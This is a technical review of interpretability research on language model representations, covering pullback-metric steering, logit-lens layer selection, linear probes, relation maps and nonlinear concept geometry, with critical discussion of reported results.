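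In the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", adding the third-person probe to λ shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through the steering. Dual steering moved the probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In general, both methods could push the concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs, the off-target distribution and the ranking of off-target words.

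For several concepts, plain addition did nearly as well on the first two measures when the probe was a difference between averages of λ, which is already the right kind of object to add to λ. Plain addition could still shift the off-target rankings considerably.

The experiments also showed that the assumption about the probe does not hold exactly. At the same probe reading, vectors produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than vectors from ordinary text, so the reading did not determine that probability. Dual steering still caused less off-target change than plain addition, but the second part of the theorem does not guarantee this for these probes.

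### Carrying the metric back

Since a small change δ at layer l changes λ by about J_l δ, its cost is

KL ≈ ½ (J_l δ)ᵀ H (J_l δ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = J_lᵀ H J_l

This is the pullback metric. The later-layer map has to include the final norm, because the softmax formula that Wang and colleagues use multiplies λ directly by the output matrix, although they do not discuss the norm when they define the map. Steering at h_l therefore always produces a λ on the ellipsoid that contains the norm's outputs, whereas dual steering at λ can move it off that ellipsoid.

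The best small step changes the concept by a chosen amount ρ at the lowest cost. Its dot product with the pulled-back probe q_W = J_lᵀu_W must be ρ, and ½ δᵀGδ must be as small as possible. At the minimum, the gradient Gδ is parallel to q_W, which gives

δ = ρ G⁻¹q_W / (q_Wᵀ G⁻¹q_W)

The steering direction is therefore G⁻¹J_lᵀu_W. If J_l were invertible, this would equal J_l⁻¹H⁻¹u_W, the change at layer l that produces a dual steering step at λ. But the final norm makes J_l non-invertible, so the formula needs a pseudoinverse or a small multiple of the identity added to G. To show that the step also minimises off-target change, Wang and colleagues again assume that all counterfactual pairs have the same odds.

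In the network with a single ReLU neuron, the first entry of λ is x + 2 max(0, y − 1). Let the second entry be y, and let H be the identity. When the neuron is on, the pulled-back probe q_W is (1, 2). Adding a fifth of it, (0.2, 0.4), changes λ by (1, 0.4), so the second entry moves as well. The metric G has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), so the steering direction G⁻¹q_W is (1, 0), which changes λ by exactly (1, 0). When the neuron is off, the probe and the steering direction are both (1, 0). The best steering direction can thus stay the same between contexts even though the pulled-back probe turns by 63 degrees.

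Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested how well the same metric predicts the KL divergence caused by small steps at a quarter, half and three quarters of a model's depth. The 11 models came from six families and had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224.

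The added multiple of the identity brings back the ordinary dot product for directions where G is small. Picozzi found that changing the activations' coordinates while keeping the same identity matrix can substantially change the steering direction. In an RMSNorm transformer with folded gains, the permitted changes of coordinates are essentially rotations, which leave the identity matrix unchanged, so the added term is consistent. The predictions still do not determine its size. Wang and colleagues set the size to the median positive eigenvalue of G, so the dot product dominates in about half of the directions that G measures.

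### The shape of the metric in real models

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small and examined how close it is to a multiple of the identity. If it were one, all directions would affect the prediction equally. They also computed G's effective rank, which uses the entropy of its eigenvalues to measure how many directions account for most of the effect.

| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Median effective rank | Share of the 768 dimensions | Distance from the nearest scaled identity |
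|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

The last column gives the size of the difference as a share of the size of G. This share is high for any matrix with a few dominant directions. Even a matrix with equal eigenvalues in half of the directions and zeros in the rest would score 71 per cent. The effective rank is easier to interpret. At layer 3 it is about 18, which means that the prediction responds mainly to changes along about 18 directions.

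G at one layer equals the next layer's G multiplied on both sides by the Jacobian of the block between them. Each block can stretch some directions and shrink others, and these effects may accumulate from the later layers back to the early ones.

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective rank of the metric H was only 3 to 6, out of 4,096 dimensions. But the approximation kept only 50 directions, so the rank could not have exceeded 50. The researchers also selected contexts where three tokens together had at least 70 per cent of the probability, which already makes H concentrated. H may be less concentrated in ordinary text.

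### Steering with the pullback metric

The steering experiments covered three of the verb changes from the Gemma study: third person, "-ing" and past tense. Wang and colleagues used 50 contexts per concept on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 on Qwen3-8B, and steered each context at several layers. They aimed for the changed form to receive 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the combined probability of both forms. To measure off-target change, they removed all the concept's tokens, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and calculated the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering.

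They compared their method, FishBack, with five others that add a fixed vector or fit one to data. CAA uses the difference between the average activations for two classes, ActAdd uses the difference between two prompts, and ITI derives its directions from probes. ReFT and Representation Surgery fit their interventions to data. The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's when both change the concept by the same amount, so a ratio above 1 means FishBack had less off-target divergence.

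| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

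The results vary a lot around the medians. On GPT-2 Small, CAA caused less off-target change than FishBack in 31 per cent of the cases. The comparisons also leave out cases where a method could not reach the target, and ActAdd reached only 13 per cent of the targets at layer 3 of that model.

FishBack has another advantage over the five methods, because it calculates a new direction for every context and updates it over 30 steps. The last row is a better test of the metric, since the Euclidean version recomputes the pulled-back probe in the same way. In that comparison, the metric reduced off-target change by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small. The figure of 2.45 for Qwen3-8B is less certain, because the Euclidean version reached only 23 to 36 per cent of the targets on that model and the comparison therefore covers only 165 of the 600 cases.

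The steps in these experiments also differ from those in the theorem. Because the solved direction can have a very small component along the probe, Wang and colleagues fix its angle to q_W at about 73 degrees on GPT-2 Small and 60 degrees on the larger models. On the larger models, the solved directions themselves typically lay only 30 to 47 degrees from q_W. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the steps FishBack took change the prediction less than the Euclidean ones.

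### The deepest layers

At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, about three quarters of the way through each model, FishBack had no significant advantage over the Euclidean version. When the researchers tested each concept and comparison method separately, they found a significant difference in only one of 18 comparisons at the Llama layer and two at the Qwen layer, but in all 18 at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small.

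Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of the advantage to a fall in the condition number of G, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When this ratio is lower, directions differ less in how much they affect the prediction, so correcting for those differences can help less. In Qwen3-8B, the condition number fell from about 120,000 at layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. In Llama-3-8B, however, it was already about 4,000 at layer 16, where ten of 18 comparisons were significant, and it had hardly changed by layer 24. The condition number alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of the advantage.

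The method turned its steps to a fixed 60 degrees from the probe, which may have contributed. The solved directions at these two layers were about 35 and 30 degrees from the probe, so the correction was roughly 2.5 and 3 times the right size. Under the metric used in the solve, a correction more than twice the right size is worse than none. But the fixed angle can't be the full explanation either, because the correction was also about twice the right size at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, where the advantage was clear.

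Picozzi reports much larger gains from the metric. In one test, the Euclidean steps caused 11 to 127 times as much accumulated KL divergence for the same change in the objective. These figures are not directly comparable with FishBack's, because the objectives and models were different and the measure added up the movement of the whole prediction from step to step. Picozzi also followed the solved direction without fixing its angle. Picozzi used the metric to predict the size of the advantage, and the median ratio of actual to predicted advantage was 0.967 over 3,515 measurements. As the steps grew, the average ratio for each strength fell from 0.92 to 0.76, as expected from a local approximation.

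### The output metric without the Jacobian

Wang and colleagues tested whether one could skip the Jacobian in the metric and use H itself at an earlier layer. They replaced G⁻¹q_W with H⁻¹q_W and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The probe was still pulled back, so only the metric was taken from the output.

On GPT-2 Small, the borrowed metric caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as the pullback metric. On Qwen3-8B, the ratios were 1.41, 1.98 and 3.56 from the earliest to the deepest layer tested. All these differences were significant. The Llama-3-8B results were inconclusive. The ratio at layer 8 was 0.98, from 18 cases, and the other two layers had only five cases each. A looser comparison, which required both methods to reach only one target, favoured the pullback metric at all three Llama layers, but only three of its 36 tests were significant.

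The samples were small because the borrowed metric reached only 22 to 37 per cent of the targets on Llama-3-8B and 13 to 20 per cent on Qwen3-8B. In most layers of these models, its direction had a cosine of about 0.95 with the pulled-back probe, so H hardly corrected the probe. On GPT-2 Small, it changed the direction more but did worse than the Euclidean version at three of the four layers.

These results are direct evidence against using the last layer's geometry in the middle of the network. However, the disadvantage of using it mostly grew towards the output, where one would expect H and G to be more alike because fewer layers remain. Wang and colleagues offer no mechanism for this.

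### What the metric leaves out

The pullback metric gives an intermediate layer a geometry derived from the model's computation, but that geometry applies only near one h_l in one context. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that G depends on h_l through both the Jacobian and the predicted distribution. Two vectors that are close in the residual stream may therefore be far apart under the metric.

G also assigns a value at or near zero to some changes that matter, such as steps along the directions that entropy neurons use. If h_L has no component along such a direction, a very small step along it does not change the length of h_L to first order, so its value under G is close to zero. A larger step makes h_L longer, which lowers the model's confidence.

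The metric measures only the effect on the next-token prediction at the position of the change. In the text about coloured boxes, it would miss how a vector added at the word "green" affects the answer seven positions later. One could add up the effects at later positions, but this would require a Jacobian for each of them and a decision about how many to include.

G measures only the effect of a change to h_l on the output, so a small effect does not mean that the new h_l resembles anything the model produces from text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) addresses this by fitting a curved surface to the activations that occur for a concept and moving along it, which gives smooth transitions between the original and the target prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that such a surface is fitted to a sample of data and is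 not guaranteed to minimize off-target change.

The evidence for FishBack is also narrow. Verb endings have many single-token pairs, which makes the probe and the off-target measure easy to define. A concept like truthfulness has no such list, so researchers would first have to decide which change in the prediction counts as the target.

### One direction for many contexts

With the pullback metric, the best steering direction at layer l is G⁻¹J_lᵀu_W, and both G and J_l change with the context. There is then no reason to expect one exact direction per concept. A fixed direction can still be a good compromise, and the metric shows how to choose it for a given set of contexts. If we add the same small vector δ in all of them, the average cost is ½ δᵀḠδ and the average change in the concept is q̄_W · δ, where the bars denote averages over the set. By the same argument as for a single context,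 the best fixed direction is

Ḡ⁻¹ q̄_W

Averaging G avoids the cancellation that affects the J-lens, because G measures the size of a direction's effect on the prediction, which is never negative. The averaged probe q̄_W can still cancel, in which case no fixed vector works well. Different sets of contexts also give different directions, so a claim that a layer has "the" direction for a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the contexts.

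Picozzi tested a version of this idea on four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. One objective was to make the models prefer true statements, and the other was to make them less sycophantic. For each objective, Picozzi learned one vector from four prompts, using a metric averaged over four reference prompts whose predictions were supposed to stay the same. Picozzi then added the vector on eight new prompts, and its average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. On continuations of the reference prompts, the vector caused about a sixth to a third as much divergence as a Euclidean vector that had the same effect on the four prompts used for learning.

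A single vector can therefore work on prompts other than the ones that produced it, even though the exact best direction varies with context. The test was small, and the reference continuations came from the same prompts that Picozzi used to build the metric. The reported effects are averages over eight prompts, so a vector could have had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some of them.

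## What probes and steering find in the middle layers

The theorems about concept directions apply only to the last layer, yet experiments usually find the most accurate probes and the most effective steering vectors at intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues consider this an open problem. In the work they review, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle of the network and got worse towards the end, and steering for political perspective also worked best in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues tested six concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, on a 28-layer model and got the best results at layer 15. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes for the location of places and the release dates of books improved until about halfway through the network and then levelled off.

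Probes and steering vectors support different claims, since a probe shows only that a concept is readable at a layer, not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues tie both claims to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts, so both can be refuted. No counterexample can refute the vaguer claim that models represent some concepts linearly, because a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover that concept.

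A linear probe's accuracy can depend on which concept it is trained to detect. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the board from the hidden states of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99 per cent accurate at the fourth layer.

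Suppose the network stores whose turn it is and whose piece stands on a square. The piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No linear function of the two stored facts separates these cases from the rest, so a linear probe can't use them to work out the piece's color. A linear probe's low score at telling black pieces from white therefore did not mean that the board was stored nonlinearly.

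### Linear maps from a subject to an answer

Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one linear map can stand in for the model's computation when it recalls a certain kind of fact, such as the capital of a country. If s is the hidden state of the subject ("France") at an intermediate layer and o is the state for the answer ("Paris") at a later one, the map is

o ≈ W s + b

where W is the average Jacobian over examples of the relation. The J-lens averages Jacobians in a similar way, but over all kinds of text. Restricting the average to one relation should leave less variation between contexts.

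Lee and colleagues reported that such maps worked well for countries and capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both. Merullo and colleagues later found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map tended to exist only when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the pretraining text. It is still unclear whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure or only accompanies it.

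*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* applies these maps to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. The researchers fitted a separate map for each level of a hierarchy, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan" and from "Japan" to "Eastern Asia". They used only facts that the model knew, and tested the maps on held-out parts of the hierarchy. For locations, they fitted them on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

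To get a direction for a parent such as Japan, they inverted the map with a low-rank pseudo-inverse, W⁺(o − b), and averaged the results over the parent's members. When used as a probe, Japan's direction should have a larger dot product with "Osaka" than other countries' directions do. To steer the model, they subtracted the true parent's direction from the subject's last token at every layer and added another parent's. They counted this as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

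The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard kind of linear probe.

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, SVM | 55% | 36% | 63% | 72% | 55% |
| Accuracy, relation map | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| Steering success, SVM | 58% | 20% | 32% | 35% | 28% |
| Steering success, relation map | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |

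The relation map did better throughout, even though the SVM's training data included some of the test data. It may steer better because its pseudo-inverse estimates a change in the subject's state that would produce the answer, which is what a steering vector should do. An SVM is trained to find a direction that separates examples, and the last-layer theory gives no reason to expect that adding such a direction is the best way to steer.

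Reading also worked more reliably than steering. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the right parent for 80 per cent of organisms, but only 12 per cent of the interventions worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted to one domain often still identified parents in another, but its directions were much worse at changing the prediction there, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The probes must therefore have relied partly on information that the model did not use for these predictions.

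The maps performed best when the pseudo-inverse kept about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, so the results do not support a single direction for each relation. The researchers intervened at every layer at once, so the steering results don't show which layers matter.

### Directions from pairs of texts

Truthfulness has no list of opposite words, so researchers usually estimate its direction from texts. They subtract the activations for a false answer from those for a true one and average the differences over many pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives a statistical justification for a very similar method.

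Let δ_i be the difference for pair i. They scale every difference to length 1 and assume that the results scatter around the true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. The maximum likelihood estimate of the concept's direction is then the direction of

Σ δ_i / ‖δ_i‖

The usual average doesn't divide each difference δ_i by its length, so longer differences count for more. A second version of the method measures this length with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, as in the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2 chat models, both versions gave almost the same directions as the usual average, especially from the middle layers onwards.

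This agreement is not evidence that the output's geometry also suits the middle layers, because the choice of length only changes the weight of each pair in the sum. If the differences already point in similar directions, any positive weights give a similar result.

Using six example questions, Nguyen and Leng found a truthfulness direction in the 7-billion-parameter model that picked the right answer to 59.7 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model itself answered 31.0 per cent correctly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71.1 and 29.9 per cent, but another way of scoring that model's own answers gave 59.2 per cent. The activations thus seem to contain information about truth that the answers don't reflect, although the size of the gap depends on the scoring. The paper's steering experiment doesn't test whether the middle-layer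 directions affect the output, because it used word concepts such as male→female and added vectors only at the last layer.

### Predicting where steering will work

People who steer models often choose the middle layer by default or find a good one by trial and error. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can predict the right layer. The measure is simple. For a set of prompts with single-token answers, it is the share of prompts for which the lens at layer l ranks the correct token first:

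A_lin(l) = (prompts where the top token under norm(h_l) · γ(y) is correct) / (all prompts)

Random guessing would score almost zero, because Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The prompts covered five kinds of task and included "2 + 5 =", "Paris is the capital of" and "The opposite of hot is".

To steer, Billa chose one answer for each task, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector at each layer was the average state for prompts with that correct answer minus the average state for the other prompts. Adding this vector to the other prompts' states should raise the probability of the chosen answer.

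Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect showed a similar pattern. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the two across layers.

| Task | Model's own accuracy | Best lens accuracy (layer) | Best accuracy with an MLP probe | Correlation with steering |
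|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 78% | 71% (24) | 95% | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 69% (23) | 90% | 0.72 |
| Word forms and opposites | 62% | 51% (24) | 65% | 0.87 |
| Analogies | 72% | 45% (24) | 63% | 0.87 |
| Geography | 60% | 28% (25) | 100% | 0.76 |

Some of the correlation arises because both quantities rise with depth. When Billa controlled for layer number, a correlation of 0.51 remained over all tasks, but the geography correlation (0.37) was no longer significant. The lens was still useful for choosing a layer to steer. Among all layers except the last, the one with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.6 per cent of the best possible steering effect on every task. Steering at layer 13, the usual default, had almost no effect.

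In a demonstration, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding the vector at layer 13 did not change the text.

At the last layer, the lens gave the right answer to 28 per cent of the geography prompts, while the model answered 60 per cent correctly. The two figures should be equal, because the lens performs the same calculation as the model at this layer, so the layer needs to be left out. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer has a different kind of representation, and attributes similar drops in other models to a mismatch with the norm. But an error in the code could also explain the drops. Applying the final norm twice, as happened in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, would affect only the last layer.

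### Which concepts respond to steering

Comparing different concepts is harder because tasks differ in wording and number of possible answers. Across the five original tasks, lens accuracy did not significantly predict which answers responded best to steering. Billa therefore wrote 25 sets of prompts in the same format, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The table shows the correlation between a concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer and its strongest steering effect, with the number of concepts in brackets.

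| Model | All concepts | Concepts with lens accuracy above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The first column overstates how well lens accuracy predicts steering effects, because many concepts scored near zero on both. Without those concepts, the relationship is moderate in two of the models and strong in the other three, though the samples are small. Lens accuracy also predicted steering effects across models, with a correlation of 0.85 between lens accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B and steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B.

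Lens accuracy closely follows the model's own accuracy, so a score near zero may just mean that the model can't do the task. This simpler explanation could account for part of the result. A steering vector for "inedible" probably wouldn't work well in a model that never gives that answer. Comparing the lens's accuracy with the model's ordinary accuracy would show how much the lens adds.

One exception was the distinction between even and odd numbers. Lens accuracy in Gemma reached 27 per cent, but steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by less than one percentage point. The problem was the steering vector. When Billa multiplied it by the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd". For Europe and Asia, where lens accuracy was 41 per cent, the chosen answer ranked third and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points.

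This test of the vector itself suggests why the lens predicts steering. Near the end of the network, few blocks remain to change the added vector, so the output matrix acts on it almost directly. We can infer little about the middle layers from this, because the remaining blocks there could convert a vector that the output matrix doesn't map to related tokens into one that it does.

### Answers that the lens cannot read

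Billa also looked for answers that are present in a layer but that the lens can't decode. Billa trained a small MLP at each layer to correct the hidden state before the final norm and the output matrix. For sequences such as days of the week, the corrected state gave the right answer to more than half of the prompts at layer 1, but the plain lens did not reach 10 per cent until layer 19. Billa concludes that the model encodes such answers nonlinearly in the layers between.

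The evidence does not establish this. On geography, the MLP was always right, although the model itself was right only 60 per cent of the time. The MLP has about 2.4 million parameters, so it may have learned the answers itself instead of finding them in the model. An answer can also be encoded linearly in directions other than those of the output matrix. The tuned lens, which only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant before the final norm, raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26 to 70 per cent.

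The tuned lens was nevertheless worse at choosing a layer for steering. It found the best layer only for geography. For analogies, steering at the layer it chose had 8 per cent of the effect of steering at the best layer, and for arithmetic the effect was slightly negative. This fits the objection by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens learns to give an answer before the model has computed it.

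Ordinary linear probes were no better. A logistic regression was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but for sequences, steering at its most accurate layer had only about 1 per cent of the largest effect. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the hidden states' 2,304 dimensions, which let a logistic regression separate any two groups. That would explain a good fit to the training prompts, but Billa tested the probe on held-out prompts. Uneven groups may be a better explanation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, so if the probe had to separate the same two groups as the steering vector, it could have scored 98 per cent by always guessing the larger group.

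### Steering the question or the answer

These results seem to contradict the many studies in which steering worked best in the middle layers. Much of the difference may come from where in the text the intervention is made. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, compared interventions at two positions in the same prompts, such as "Four months from January is". They used all 144 combinations of month and interval with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

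One experiment changed the starting month in the question by adding the difference between two months' average states to the state at that month's token. The answer moved by the right amount only when the change was made in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the number of months in the question also worked only in those layers.

The other experiment changed the answer at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The steering vector was the difference between the average states for two predicted months, and it had an effect only in about the last third of the layers.

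The most effective layers for steering a concept therefore depend on whether the vector changes the question or the answer. A change to the starting month can still alter the calculation until the later attention steps have read the month. At the last token, the vector can't change the answer until the model has computed one. Billa steered towards answers, which explains why the middle layers had so little effect. Shafran and Geva's experiment with coloured boxes is also consistent with this, since adding "green" at the word itself had more effect than adding it at the end.

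Using passages from Wikipedia, Haim and McNamee also compared the angle between two hidden states with the KL divergence between the model's predictions at those positions, averaged over both directions. When the states belonged to different words, angle and divergence were unrelated in early layers and clearly correlated in late ones. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to the divergence at any depth, because the lengths of the states varied for other reasons. When every state belonged to a full stop, both angle and distance gradually became more informative about the predictions with depth.

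They then gave a state the average direction for another month while keeping its length. This changed the answer when applied at the last token in the late layers, but failed at the starting month in every layer. Changing only the length failed at both positions in every layer.

Haim and McNamee conclude that geometry controls the prediction only in late layers. This is well supported for the last token but too strong for the network as a whole, because adding a vector to the starting month did work in early layers. The purely angular change may have failed there because it replaces the entire direction of the state, including whatever else the state contains about the sentence. Haim and McNamee also suggest that different stages of the network may need different inner products, which agrees with FishBack's finding that the output metric was a poor substitute for the pullback metric at earlier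 layers.

### Circles, spirals and curved surfaces

Some concepts lie along circles or spirals rather than a straight line. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles at intermediate layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several models represent numbers along a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. A spiral combines a line with a circle, so it could represent both a number's size and a repeating property such as its last digit.

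Some linear methods still work when concepts are arranged in a circle. In a made-up example, the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, with January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (−1, 0). Each month's unembedding vector equals its position. The dot product is then always highest for the right month, so linear probes can tell all twelve apart.

Steering by a fixed step fails, however. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it to July gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closest to June. The same vector moves January forwards a month and July backwards a month, so no single direction represents "one month later".

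A straight line from January to July passes through (0, 0), the center of the circle, where every month has the same logit. Manifold steering moves along a surface fitted to the activations, so it follows the circle through the months in between. Straight vectors can still reach the end point, as the month experiments show, so following the curve matters most for intermediate values.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe another way in which a concept can lack a single direction. They propose that models store combinations of a word and its role, such as "chef" as the subject of a sentence. In their formula, every combination has its own vector, and the state is the sum of these vectors after a linear map:

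h = W vec(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i stands for the word, r_i for its role, and ⊗ for the table of products of each entry of f_i with each entry of r_i. The vec operation turns that table into a single list. Linear probes can recover the subject from such a state, but the vector for "chef" as subject differs from the one for "chef" as object. The formula explained over 60 per cent of the variance in three language models for simple sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The probes on language models used the last layer, so this is only a possible account of the middle layers.

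These examples refute the strong claim that every concept is a direction, but they do not show that curved shapes are typical of the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have found nonlinear representations most often at the last layer, which makes their puzzle harder. This finding is compatible with the softmax formula, which makes the log-odds of tokens linear in λ but does not require the contexts to lie along a line.

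### Do linear inputs explain linear concepts?

Every attention head multiplies the states it reads by a fixed matrix, and so does the output layer. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this forces models to use the same directions for a concept in every context. Suppose a concept f can be read through a matrix W:

φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

for some fixed vector φ and some function g. Then the vector Wᵀφ is a probe for f that works in every context. This is true, but the proof assumes most of what it is meant to explain. It starts from a concept that one linear readout can recover everywhere, while the puzzle is why there are such concepts. The argument also leaves out the norms that come before these matrices.

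Nor does a linear input force the model to store a concept linearly. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two entries, x and y, is 1 and the other is 0. An MLP with two ReLU neurons can detect it:

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Both neurons begin with a linear step, but no linear probe can separate the two cases. Different heads can also read the same concept along different directions.

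Saurez and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the output matrix. It solved about 95 per cent of the validation problems, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20 per cent. With other random starting values, the network sometimes arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the probe succeeded, so a network with a nonlinear output can develop linear structure but doesn't need it.

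This is good evidence that the type of output matters, but the probe used the states just before the output. The result therefore helps explain linear structure at the last layer, where a theory already exists, more than in the middle layers.

They also tested inside the network, comparing the output of each attention head in LLaMA3-8B for a plain name, such as "France", with its output for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four sets of concepts, the output for the name was more similar to the outputs for descriptions of the same concept than to those for other concepts in 86 to 98 per cent of the heads. Models evidently reuse directions to some extent, but this similarity is not enough to confirm the theorem's much stronger prediction that the vector for the name is proportional to the concept's direction.

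### Why the best results are often in the middle

A more direct explanation for the location is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Information about a text's mood or topic helps to predict the next word, but once the model has computed that prediction, the final state at that position doesn't have to retain it. If so, concepts describing the text should be clearest in the middle layers, and those describing the next word near the end.

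The evidence mostly fits. Sentiment and political perspective peak in the middle layers, while the single-word answers in Gemma responded to steering at layers 22 to 24 of 26. The month experiments are the best test because they use the same concept in the same models and change only its role. The evidence on refusal is less clear. In a 16-layer Llama model, Billa found that harmful and harmless prompts were easy to separate, and that steering worked well, from layer 8 through the last layer.

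Specialisation explains why a concept might fade in late layers, but not why it should be linear before then. Lee and colleagues object in the same way to earlier explanations of why intermediate states are more useful in general. Training on frequent facts may contribute to linearity, as the relation maps suggest, but it does not explain why linearity would appear in the middle layers in particular.

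Some of the linear structure may also come from the probes. A linear probe can usually fit even random labels when there are more dimensions than examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. Even high accuracy on new examples doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. In the J-lens experiments, most of what the probes measured had little direct effect on the model's answers.

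Flexible probes can exaggerate the evidence for readable concepts in any layer. But a probe's flexibility cannot explain why steering works in the middle layers, because adding a vector along a direction that the later layers ignore would not change the output.
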